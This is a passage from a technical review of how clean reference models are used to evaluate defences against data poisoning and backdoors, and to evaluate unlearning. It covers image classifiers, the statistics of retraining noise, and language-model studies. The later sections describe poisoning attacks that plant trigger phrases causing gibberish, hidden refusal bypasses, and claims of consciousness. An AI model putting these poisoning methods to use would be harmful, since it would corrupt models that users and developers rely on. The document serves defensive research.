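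REM instead directs the corruption into new channels that can be deleted. It first adds these untrained channels to the network and makes the original part unlearn the found poison. It then continues training on all the data, including the unfound poison. Each example passes through the original part and its own random selection of the new channels, except that all the found poison shares one selection. The shared channels learn the corruption, and REM then deletes all the new channels. In a test with half of a patch backdoor's poison known, the original part initially gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned pictures, but this fell to about 10% within five epochs.

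The researchers corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in each of the three ways and varied α from 10% to 100%. The table gives averages over all 30 combinations. The first score is accuracy on the corrupted training pictures, judged by their true labels. Corrected accuracy is a related score, but Goel and colleagues measured it on unseen test pictures.

| Repair | Accuracy on corrupted training pictures | Clean accuracy |
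|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the found poison | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM therefore beat retraining with an incomplete deletion set, without SSD's loss of ordinary accuracy. The averages don't show how close it came to the clean-subset oracle, because the retraining row averages that oracle (α = 100%) with results at nine values of α where poison remained. As an upper limit, Schoepf and colleagues use an oracle defence, a version of REM that is given the full set of corrupted examples when it assigns the channels. REM came close to this version, but a network trained only on clean data could still do better than both.

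In graph networks, the links between examples provide further clues about which examples are manipulated. Kolipaka and colleagues found that their repair method, Cognac, could beat retraining with only 5% of the manipulated papers or links known. On a citation network of about 170,000 papers, Cognac's accuracy on the affected classes was more than ten points higher than retraining's. Cognac identifies the neighbours that the known manipulations influence most, and some of these neighbours are also manipulated. Retraining does not use the links to undo manipulations that have not been found.

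*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) says that existing methods degrade rapidly when the developer has found less than 80% of the manipulated data. That is true of retraining against a backdoor, but too broad for existing methods in general, given the results of SSD, REM and Cognac.

### Knowing the trigger but none of the poisoned examples

A developer may know what the attack looks like but have none of the original training data, which makes α zero. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) presents a repair for this situation called CUTS. The developer collects some new pictures, adds the trigger and the attacker's label to them, and briefly trains the poisoned network on them, which strengthens the backdoor. The change in the weights roughly gives the backdoor's direction, and CUTS subtracts a multiple of that change from the poisoned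 network's weights. It uses the smallest multiple that brings the ASR on the new pictures down to 1%.

The experiments tested CUTS on CLIP, a large pretrained image network, with poison rates of 2%, 10% and 20% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The score multiplies clean accuracy by the share of triggered pictures on which the attack fails. Averaged over the six attacks, the poisoned networks scored 0, Potion 54.5, CUTS 90.3 and the clean-subset oracle 94.5, so CUTS has a recovery fraction of 96%. Its α of zero doesn't reflect how much the developer knew, because the new pictures had the same trigger and target label as the real poison.

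Potion also received only the new pictures in this test. At a poison rate of 2% on CIFAR-10, it lowered the ASR to 0.9% and kept clean accuracy at 98.4%. At 10%, the ASR was 0.5%, but clean accuracy was 10.5%, about the same as random guessing.

Random label errors were harder for CUTS to undo. Its average recovery fraction was 69% on CLIP and 35% on networks trained from random weights. The oracle also got worse as the clean subset shrank. With 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, the oracle trained on the remaining fifth of the images and scored 86.9%, compared with 90.2% when 10% were wrong. At the 80% error rate, CUTS raised accuracy from 24.9% to 64.9%, which is 65% of the way to the oracle's 86.9% and 61% of the way to 90.2%.

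Mozafari and colleagues also tried CUTS on Clothing1M, a dataset whose label errors arose naturally. CUTS raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, while fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures with clean labels reached 71.6%. They report no recovery fraction for either, since an oracle would require knowing which training labels are wrong.

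## Repeated retraining and the variation of the reference model

The recovery fractions so far use a fixed number for the oracle's score, but retraining noise changes that score from run to run. A(C) is a distribution over the models that the training procedure could produce from C, and a single run samples one of them.

### Where the differences come from

A training program sets a network's initial weights at random, shuffles the images before each pass through the data, and often flips or crops them at random. A researcher can repeat these choices by reusing the same seed, the number that determines them. Graphics processors introduce variation that is harder to control. They add long lists of numbers in an order that can change from run to run, and because they round after each addition, the totals can differ in the last digits.

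Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, separately measured the sources of variation between training runs on CIFAR-10. For each source, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that source. Average accuracy was about 90%. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points for initial weights, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for flips and crops, and 0.22 for processor arithmetic. When everything varied at once, it was 0.26, hardly more than for any one source.

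The reason seems to be that training magnifies tiny differences. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, the standard deviation was still 0.21 points. Linear classifiers, by contrast, all gave identical predictions after such a change. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, also found a large effect from arithmetic alone. With initial weights and data order fixed, the standard deviation of the test loss was still more than 80% of its usual value.

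A training run can be repeated exactly with some effort. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports identical training results on three types of GPU. This helps people check an experiment, but it recreates only one of the models that retraining could produce and gives no information about the others.

### How much the scores vary

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, and Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, retrained image classifiers thousands of times. The table shows their clean accuracy results and one from Summers and Dinneen.

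| Experiment | Runs | Standard deviation | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training (Picard) | 10,000 | 0.23 points | 1.8 points |
| CIFAR-10, longer training (Picard) | 500 | 0.20 points | 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 (Jordan) | 60,000 | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |
| ImageNet, pretrained network (Picard) | 50 | 0.10 points | 0.4 points |
| ImageNet, from scratch (Summers and Dinneen) | 20 | 0.10 points | not given |

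Most of the variation in test accuracy between random seeds doesn't reflect better or worse networks. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test pictures into two halves and found that the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that with an unlimited supply of similar test pictures, the standard deviation of accuracy between networks would be about 0.03 points instead of 0.15. The rest comes from borderline test pictures that each network happens to get right or wrong. An oracle's underlying accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore very stable, but researchers compare scores on a finite test set, so the noise still affects the comparison.

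Accuracy can vary more between training runs on inputs unlike the training data. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, Jordan estimated an underlying standard deviation in accuracy of 0.03 points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 on sketches. Triggered pictures are also unlike anything in an oracle's training data, so its ASR and corrected accuracy may well vary more than its clean accuracy. Other properties can vary much more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of inputs for which one can prove that no small change would alter a network's answer, and reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds.

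Poisoned networks also vary between training runs. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four backdoor attacks, using five seeds for each. For three of the attacks, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) differed by less than half a percentage point between seeds. For WaNet, the ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, so a researcher who tested a repair on the weakest WaNet network would start from an ASR 36 points lower than on the strongest.

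Defences also add variation. In ten repeated trials on CIFAR-100, *SoK* (2025) found that clean accuracy was stable for most defences but that the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. In a language-model experiment in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the ASR was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. With one seed per setting, the researchers couldn't tell whether this jump reflected a sharp threshold or chance, so they ran more seeds at finer steps. The seed also determined which examples were poisoned, and that choice is another source of variation in any poisoning experiment.

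### When noise swamps the recovery fraction

Suppose a poisoned network has a clean accuracy of 92.5% and a defence raises it to 92.8%. The recovery fraction then depends on which oracle the researcher happened to train:

| Oracle's clean accuracy | Oracle minus poisoned | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 92.7% | 0.2 points | 150% |
| 93.0% | 0.5 points | 60% |
| 93.3% | 0.8 points | 37.5% |

The defence has gained 0.3 points in every row. A shift of 0.3 points in the oracle's score is two standard deviations in Jordan's experiment and little more than one in Summers and Dinneen's, so all three rows could come from the same training recipe. The other two scores are also noisy. If the oracle's true score is 0.5 points above the poisoned network's, and each score comes from one run with a standard deviation of 0.25, the poisoned network will score higher than the oracle about 8% of the time,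 which makes the denominator negative and the fraction meaningless.

Tajalli and colleagues' main experiment has denominators of this kind. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, their clean network scored 87.7%, and 12 of the 19 backdoored networks scored higher, up to 88.9%. Backdoors are unlikely to improve a classifier this often. Each network was trained only once, so a clean network that scored low by chance could explain much of the pattern. Testing more attacks wouldn't average out this error, because every comparison uses the same clean network.

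The same problem occurs in "weak-to-strong" experiments, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. These experiments use the same ratio, with the weak model's score as the starting point and the score of a strong model trained on correct labels as the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the ratio as invalid when the weak model scores above the ceiling, as it did on one test, with 89.4% against 89.1%. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4% on a mathematics test, the ceiling was 19.6% and the best method scored 21.8%, a recovery of 127%.

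### Intervals, paired seeds and equivalence tests

With repeated runs, a researcher can calculate a confidence interval for the gap before dividing by it. With five oracle runs, five poisoned runs and a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the 95% interval for a measured gap of 0.5 points is about 0.14 to 0.86. Even if the defence's gain were known to be exactly 0.3 points, the recovery fraction could then be anything from 35% to over 200%. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 points would take about 48 runs of each network. Researchers should therefore report the difference in percentage points, which suits clean accuracy better than the fraction, with its interval.

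For methods that repair a trained network, it matters which part of the experiment the researcher repeats. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, point out that many papers train one network and then run the repair several times on it. Let I be the number of starting networks and J the number of repair runs on each. Let T be the variance between starting networks, and U the variance between repair runs on the same network. The average score then has the variance

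(T + U/J) / I.

Repeating the repair on one network reduces only the variance due to the repair (U), not the variance due to training (T). For UNSIR, an unlearning method with random steps, T was 38.6 and U was 22.9 for accuracy on the class that the network was supposed to forget. The average over ten repairs of one network therefore has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for the average over one repair on each of ten separately trained networks.

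SSD, the weight-shrinking method that removed a backdoor with only 10% of the poison known, has no random steps in Lanyon's corrected version of its code, so rerunning it on the same network gives the same result. Across 75 starting networks, its accuracy on the retained data had a standard deviation of nearly ten points, so reruns on a single network can make it look more reliable than it is. Estimating its average accuracy to within one point would take hundreds of trained networks. Retraining from scratch usually varied much less than the approximate methods. These experiments deleted whole classes and involved no backdoors, but they give reason for caution about SSD's earlier results, which came from three seeds.

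Pairing can make an estimate from a few runs more precise. The researcher trains the poisoned network and the oracle with the same seed, takes the difference within each pair, and averages the differences. *RULER* (2026) uses this design so that differences in initial weights don't affect its comparison of a model before unlearning with its retrained oracle. If a seed affects both networks similarly, its effect cancels out in the difference. But if changing one weight by a single bit produces nearly the full variation between runs, changing the training data may too, and a shared seed may cancel very little. The spread of the paired differences shows whether pairing has helped. Pairing is more likely to help when comparing a poisoned network with its repaired version, because the repair starts from the poisoned network's own weights.

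A defender who wants to show that a repaired network is as good as an oracle also needs an equivalence test. Finding no significant difference proves little, because with three runs almost any difference will fail to reach significance. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the networks differ by at least some tolerance, such as 0.3 points, and the data must reject this in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the two networks pass if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. An interval from −0.5 to 0.2 therefore fails even though it contains zero, and one from −0.2 to −0.1 passes even though it excludes zero. The researcher has to choose the tolerance before seeing the results.

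### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two networks with the same accuracy can still behave differently. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, pairs of networks that were each about 90% accurate disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. A defended network that disagrees with its oracle on 10% of the images may therefore be as close to that oracle as another oracle would be. *AI Engram* (2026) measures the similarity between retrained models, which is below 1.0, and uses it as a realistic upper bound for unlearning methods.

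For some images, a single oracle cannot show what the model would have answered without the attack. Jordan describes a CIFAR-10 test image that 36.2% of the 60,000 networks classified correctly. A single oracle is either right or wrong on that image, so it cannot show that a model trained without the attack would have about a 36.2% chance of classifying it correctly.

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares 100 models produced by an unlearning method with 100 models retrained without the deleted data. For each input, it records every model's margin, which measures how far the correct class is ahead of the others. It then measures the distance between the two groups' distributions of margins with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. It repeats this for deleted examples, retained examples and examples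 that no model trained on. It reports both the average distance and the 95th percentile, because a good average can hide large errors on a few inputs.

Comparison with an oracle reveals a problem with methods such as Scrub that deliberately raise the loss on the deleted examples. The right target is the oracle's loss, which differs from example to example. The loss on a deleted picture that closely resembles many retained ones should hardly change. As Scrub continues, it overshoots the target on some examples before reaching it on others. By this measure, earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

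As an experiment, Georgiev and colleagues gave a trained network the outputs of real oracles and trained it to reproduce them on the deleted examples and a sample of the retained ones. The network also came close to the oracles on other inputs, using less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Because this requires an oracle, their practical method instead predicts the oracle's outputs from how other networks responded to the removal of training examples. It came close to the quality of full retraining, but the most accurate predictions required tens of thousands of extra training runs, a one-time computation that they exclude from their efficiency figures.

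Most users don't need to match the whole distribution. Georgiev and colleagues note that any useful group of models trained without the deleted data could serve as the reference, including models from a different training procedure. A repaired network that is better than the oracles would fail their main test, but that wouldn't make it unsafe.

A close match to an oracle can also be uninformative if the test can't detect the data's influence. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines this with exact retraining and, in one comparison, finds little separation between the original and retrained models. A method that did nothing would look as good as an oracle on such a test. Researchers should first check that the test separates the poisoned models from the oracles by more than the oracles differ among themselves.

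### Testing the retrained reference itself

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) ran a retrained reference model through the same tests as the methods being compared against it. Their study is about deleting invented facts from language models and involves no poisoning, but the reference has the same role as an oracle in backdoor research.

They used nine small open models from five families, with five seeds each, for a total of 45 combinations, which they call cells. In each cell, they trained a model on four invented facts to be forgotten later and four to be kept, mixed with ordinary text. To build the matched reference, they replayed the training from the same starting model without the four facts to be forgotten. Various unlearning methods then produced 820 candidate models.

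Yang and Yeung measure a model's knowledge of a fact by its loss on the correct answer, which is −ln p nats, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. A probability of 50% is a loss of 0.69 nats, and 5% is 3.0 nats. Each additional nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

To measure retraining noise, Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference model three times in one cell of each family and compared the losses fact by fact, after subtracting the starting model's loss. In the median family, the 90th percentile of the differences was 0.93 nats, a factor of 2.5 in probability. This percentile ranged from 0.82 nats in the most stable family to 2.92 in the least stable. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that three rebuilds per family give only a rough estimate, but the noise is clearly too large to ignore.

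They had also set three fixed conditions for certifying a candidate. It had to show no sign of the deleted facts when tested with new phrasings, its loss on the kept facts had to be at most 0.5 nats, and after relearning the deleted facts it had to be within 0.5 nats of the original model. The reference passed the memory test in 43 of the 45 cells, the test on kept facts in 11, the relearning test in 7, and all three in only one.

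Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all three conditions, because the thresholds were too strict. The original model, which had learned the kept facts and never had to forget anything, met the 0.5-nat limit on those facts in only 4 cells, and its median loss was 1.20 nats. The relearning step changed even this model by more than the permitted amount in 31 cells. Without the reference model's results, the low pass rate would have looked like a failure of the unlearning methods.

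Yang and Yeung then set new thresholds relative to the reference, using each family's retraining noise as the tolerance. 38 candidates passed, 29 of them from the family with the noisiest retraining. When they applied the smallest family's tolerance to all, only 4 passed. A noisy reference is easier to match, so a tolerance based on noise alone can let candidates pass because the experiment is unstable.

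### The inputs on which closeness counts

Researchers often judge unlearning by comparing a candidate's outputs with the reference's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that candidates rated adequate by this standard still retained the deleted facts. On paraphrases held out of both training and unlearning, the loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than for facts the model had never learned, which means the candidates gave the correct answers about 17 times the probability expected without that knowledge. The loss gap is three times the median retraining noise, so variation between retrained references is unlikely to explain it.

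Many of the methods apparently suppressed particular wordings, since between 77% and 87% of the candidates from methods that train directly on the facts failed the memory test on paraphrases. Passing that test doesn't prove forgetting either, because it only detects signs of remaining knowledge. Of the 322 candidates that passed, only 28% were equivalent, within a tolerance of 0.93 nats, to a model that had never learned the facts.

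Closeness to an oracle is evidence only about the kinds of input tested. A model repaired by training on pictures with a white patch in one corner might match the oracle on that patch but still respond to a fainter patch, or to one a few pixels away. The comparison should include pictures with the exact trigger, pictures with variations of it, and ordinary pictures, especially of the target class. None of these should have been used in the repair. The distance between two oracles on the same pictures shows how close a match to expect.

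Even a match on new inputs doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Yang and Yeung lowered the original model's scores for the words in the deleted answers, without changing anything it had learned. In 12 of the 45 cells, the resulting model passed every test that relied only on its outputs. More training would have exposed it, because a model that still has the facts relearns them almost immediately.

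## Language-model experiments with matched clean training runs

Developers train a large language model in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. An attacker can poison either stage, so anyone building an oracle model must decide how much of the training to redo without the poison.

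### Three reference models

Papers on language models use three references, and each isolates something different.

| Reference | What the poisoned model had in addition | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | The entire fine-tuning run | Ordinary fine-tuning and poison together |
| The same model fine-tuned on clean data | Poison in the fine-tuning data | The poison alone |
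| A model pretrained without the poison | Poison in the pretraining text | The poison alone, if any later training is the same |

For any score, the differences add up:

poisoned − original = (clean fine-tuned − original) + (poisoned − clean fine-tuned).

Ordinary fine-tuning can have a large effect on a model. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) point out in *Beyond Average Safety* that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data are benign. So if a model refuses fewer harmful requests after poisoned fine-tuning, the poison may have caused only part of the change.

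The original model is still the right reference for some purposes. Entesari and Fazlyab want to stop fine-tuning from damaging a model's safety, whatever the cause. Their method limits the share of safety examples whose loss exceeds its value before fine-tuning by more than a set amount. A real defender can calculate this share because it requires the original model but no clean copy of the fine-tuning data.

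However, a model fine-tuned on poisoned data can outperform the original model. In *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on a partly poisoned set of worked solutions raised a model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 78.0% to 88.2%.

### An effect of the dataset that looks like an effect of the poison

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short answers to a standard collection of instructions. The poisoned versions were meant to make a model favour a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The model that wrote the poisoned answers also wrote the clean control answers, with the same request for brevity but without the attacker's instruction. The table gives the average length, in characters, of the fine-tuned models' answers to a separate set of questions.

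| Model | Original | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 273 | 32 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 287 | 34 | 32 |
| Gemma-3 | 512 | 42 | 33 |
| OLMo-2 | 307 | 36 | 27 |

The clean run shows that the dataset's short answers caused the entire 88% drop in answer length after poisoned fine-tuning. A researcher who compared the poisoned model only with the original GPT-4.1 might well attribute the drop to the poison.

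Gemma-3's answers were 22% shorter after poisoned fine-tuning than after clean fine-tuning, and OLMo-2's were 24% shorter. The difference may come from the poison, retraining noise, or an imperfect match between the datasets. Draganov and colleagues filtered the poisoned answers to remove explicit references to the target, but they don't describe doing the same for the control. A stricter control would leave out the instructions that the filter removed from the poisoned dataset.

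The control can also reveal harm. The poisoned models scored lower than the clean ones on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table gives scores for models trained on answers written by Gemma-3, with the poisoned scores averaged over four targets.

| Model | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 56% | 29% |
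| Gemma-3 | 43% | 17% |
| OLMo-2 | 18% | 14% |

When GPT-4.1 wrote the training answers, the average losses were smaller, about 1 to 10 points. Each clean score seems to come from a single run, but ordinary retraining noise is far too small to explain a 27-point gap. The poison, or some other difference between the datasets, apparently damaged the models' general ability.

The clean runs also show how high ASR is without poisoning. ASR here is the share of "name your favourite" questions that a model answers with the attacker's target. With Gemma-3's answers as training data, the average ASR was 51% after poisoned fine-tuning and 0.25% after clean fine-tuning, so the clean rate hardly matters. It mattered more in a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack aimed to make the model claim to be conscious or to be smarter than people and other models.

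| Training | Claims to be conscious | Claims to be smarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0% |
| Clean data | 16% | 10% |
| Poisoned data | 56% | 100% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced 10 of the 100 points in the last column, so measuring against the original model would overstate the poison's effect by 10 points.

*Phantom Transfer* also includes a control for the effect of deleting data, because a filter that deletes the wrong examples might still weaken an attack by shrinking the training set. Draganov and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the poisoned data and trained on the rest. The average ASR was 51% with no deletion, 56% with random deletion, and 48% with a filter that had a full description of the attack. Random deletion probably doesn't strengthen an attack, so the 5-point rise gives a rough idea of the noise, and the filter's 8-point advantage over random deletion is not much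 larger.

It isn't always clear which model a paper means by "clean". In one audit, Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly and had a judge model decide whether the replies were suspicious. The judge flagged the poisoned models in 100% of evaluations and the control in 30%. They describe the control as "unpoisoned Gemma-3", which could mean the original model or the one fine-tuned on clean data. If it was the original, the judge may have flagged the poisoned models partly because their answers were extremely short.

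### Twelve poisoned models and their originals

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each was fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples of a further task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model include a particular word, or any word from a category, in its output for that task. The task itself set off the behaviour, so no separate trigger was needed. Eleven of the 12 models had an ASR above 70%, each in its most vulnerable setting.

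To check for side effects, Sun and colleagues compared the poisoned models with their originals on three general benchmarks. The mean absolute difference was 1.0 percentage point, and the largest was 3.4. A developer who compared a model's scores on these benchmarks before and after fine-tuning would therefore see little sign of the poisoning.

The comparison doesn't show that the poison is harmless, though. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning raises a model's score by two points and the poison lowers it by three. The poisoned model ends up only one point below the original, so the poison's effect looks negligible. Ordinary fine-tuning can also cause a drop that a reader attributes to the poison. Sun and colleagues' definition of a successful attack requires output quality comparable to that of a model trained only on clean data, but they used a different reference.

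A clean fine-tuned control would also help explain Sun and colleagues' results on spillover, the share of outputs on unrelated tasks that contain the attacker's words. Spillover averaged 0.47%, up from zero before fine-tuning, and they conclude that the poison caused all of it. But the 1,000 ordinary examples could also have taught a model to mention a year or an animal more often. Only a model trained on those examples without the poison can rule this out.

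A clean control is needed more on the attacked task, because one of the attacker's words was "birds", which many ordinary poems contain. A clean model would have an ASR above zero on this word unless the scoring required the capital letters used in the poisoned examples. Sun and colleagues found that words common on the web had higher ASRs, and they suggest that such words are easier to elicit from a model. But clean models may already use those words more often, and a control would measure how much more.

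A control trained on only the 1,000 ordinary examples would show the total effect of the 10 added examples. That effect may include teaching the model something about writing poems, because those 10 are its only fine-tuning examples of the attacked task. Adding 10 clean poems to the control's training data would instead isolate the effect of the attacker's words.

Either control must use the same training method as the poisoned run. Sun and colleagues measured a mean attack success rate of 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They attribute the gap to dilution of the poison's signal, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

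Compute can't be the main obstacle here. A LoRA run takes about half an hour on one GPU, and the whole study took about 550 runs, or about 275 GPU-hours. One clean run for each of the 12 models would add six GPU-hours. With the same ordinary examples in every setting, each clean model could serve as the reference for all the attacks on its poisoned counterparts.

### Matched runs in pretraining

Measuring the effect of poisoned pretraining requires a reference model that was also pretrained. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, matching each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, number of training tokens and schedule. They tested both models in each pair on the same clean text at the same point in training.

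Their measure is perplexity, which is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The damage from poisoning is

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05, or 5%. Δ measures the change in general language ability, not whether a backdoor works. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than most attack studies because they wanted to measure overall harm.

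They tried two kinds of poison, one with gibberish replies and one with replies in French. In both cases the damage roughly followed a power law in the poison rate b:

Δ ≈ C·bᵃ.

The exponent a measures how fast the damage grows as the poison rate rises. Doubling the poison rate doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and stage of training.

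A simple argument predicts an exponent of exactly 2. At poison rate b, the training loss is (1 − b) times the loss on clean text plus b times the loss on poison. If both losses vary smoothly with the weights, a little poison moves the best weights a distance proportional to b. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises in proportion to the square of that distance, and therefore to b². Halder and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem, so any other exponent means that one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

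One assumption is that the clean model has reached the minimum. Real pretraining stops earlier, where the loss on test text may still have a slope. If so, a small change in the weights changes the loss in proportion to b, which gives an exponent of 1. The researchers accept this as part of the explanation, but it cannot produce a fractional exponent.

The analysis uses a simplified regression problem in which a few clean examples carry unusually strong signals and the learner caps the influence of any single example. A higher cap preserves more of these rare signals but also gives poison more influence, so the best cap depends on the poison rate. Damage grows as a power of the poison rate, with an exponent that depends on q, which describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The exponent is 2 − 2/q if data are plentiful for every parameter, and q/(q + 2) if data and parameters grow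 in a fixed proportion. At q = 2, doubling the poison rate doubles the damage in the first case (exponent 1) and raises it by about 41% in the second (exponent 0.5).

Simulations of the simplified problem matched both formulas, but it is less certain that the formulas apply to real language models. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time works like the cap, because training hardly changes the weights in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but they call this a modelling hypothesis.

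An error in the clean run could also produce a fractional exponent. Suppose the true Δ is 1% at a poison rate of 1% and 10% at a rate of 10%, which gives an exponent of exactly 1. If the clean model's perplexity is 0.5% too low, the two values become about 1.5% and 10.5%, and the fitted exponent drops to 0.85. Repeating the clean run would show how large such errors are.

### Whether the poison displaces clean text

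Halder and colleagues inserted poisoned documents between the clean ones and deleted nothing, so the poisoned dataset contains all the clean text. But every model of a given size trains for the same number of steps, with the same number of tokens per step, so the poison displaces some clean text during training. The model with 774 million parameters trains on 16.5 billion tokens. At a poison rate of 10%, about 1.65 billion of these are poison, which leaves about 14.9 billion tokens of clean text, compared with 16.5 billion for its clean counterpart.

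The measured damage combines the effects of adding the poison and losing the missing text. Researchers could separate the two by training another clean model on 14.9 billion tokens, with its schedule shortened to match. That model would be equivalent to a clean-subset oracle, while the clean model with the full budget corresponds to an original-data oracle.

Losing clean text may also affect the exponent. For small poison rates, the amount of clean text lost grows in proportion to b, and the resulting damage probably does too, which by itself would give an exponent of 1. The paper's theory predicts exponents near 1 early in training, when additional text is likely to help most. The theory accounts for the lost text with the factor (1 − b), but the experiments don't measure its effect separately.

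### Controls from within the poisoned model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the poisoned documents displace a negligible amount of clean text. Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each combination of model size and amount of text with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, which gave 24 settings. They used three random seeds for each setting, for a total of 72 models.

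The attack aimed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest model when it was trained on the standard amount of text. Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned documents determines whether the attack succeeds, and that their percentage of the training data hardly matters.

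The researchers trained all 72 models on poisoned data, and their "control" is each poisoned model's own output without the trigger. They had each model continue ordinary texts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, and every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents finished with an increase above 200.

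This design is good for testing the trigger because both sets of continuations come from the same weights, so retraining noise can't affect the difference between them. It doesn't show whether the trigger would also disturb a model that had never seen the poison, but the results from the models with 100 poisoned documents nearly settle that. Those models received the same trigger and did not break down, so the phrase alone is evidently not enough to cause a breakdown.

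The design cannot show whether the poison changes a model's ordinary writing, because such a change would also affect the continuations without the trigger. Detecting it would require models pretrained on the same text without the poison. Training three seeds for each of the eight combinations of model size and text would take 24 more runs and increase the study's compute by a third.

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. They compared it on standard benchmarks with a clean reference, a version fine-tuned without poison, and the two performed similarly. The small difference can be attributed to the poison, unlike the one-point difference in *PoisonForge*.

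### When a clean run is too expensive

Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 470 times as much computation as one with 600 million. The leading companies' models need far more, and hardly anyone would pretrain one a second time just for a reference.

Branching from a saved checkpoint takes less compute than a full training run. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training code and many intermediate checkpoints. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its training, after 71,000 steps, and continued for up to 300 steps with poison mixed in. A clean branch of the same length would take about 0.2% of the original training. Later checkpoints from the original run, which continued without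 this poison, could also provide a reference with no extra training.

Comparing branches measures only the effect of poison added after the split, because both branches were trained on any poison in the earlier text. A short branch can also make an attack seem to last longer than it does. When Souly and colleagues trained a model with a language-switching backdoor on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

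Even fine-tuning can be too expensive to repeat often. The experiments in *Phantom Transfer* cost several thousand dollars, and Draganov and colleagues could not afford to run every condition five times, so they averaged over different models and targets instead. The average is strong evidence that the attack works in general, but it gives no error margin for any one model and target. The 32 clean results they list probably come from only eight models, each scored for four targets, because the clean data don't depend on the target and the exam scores cover only eight clean models.

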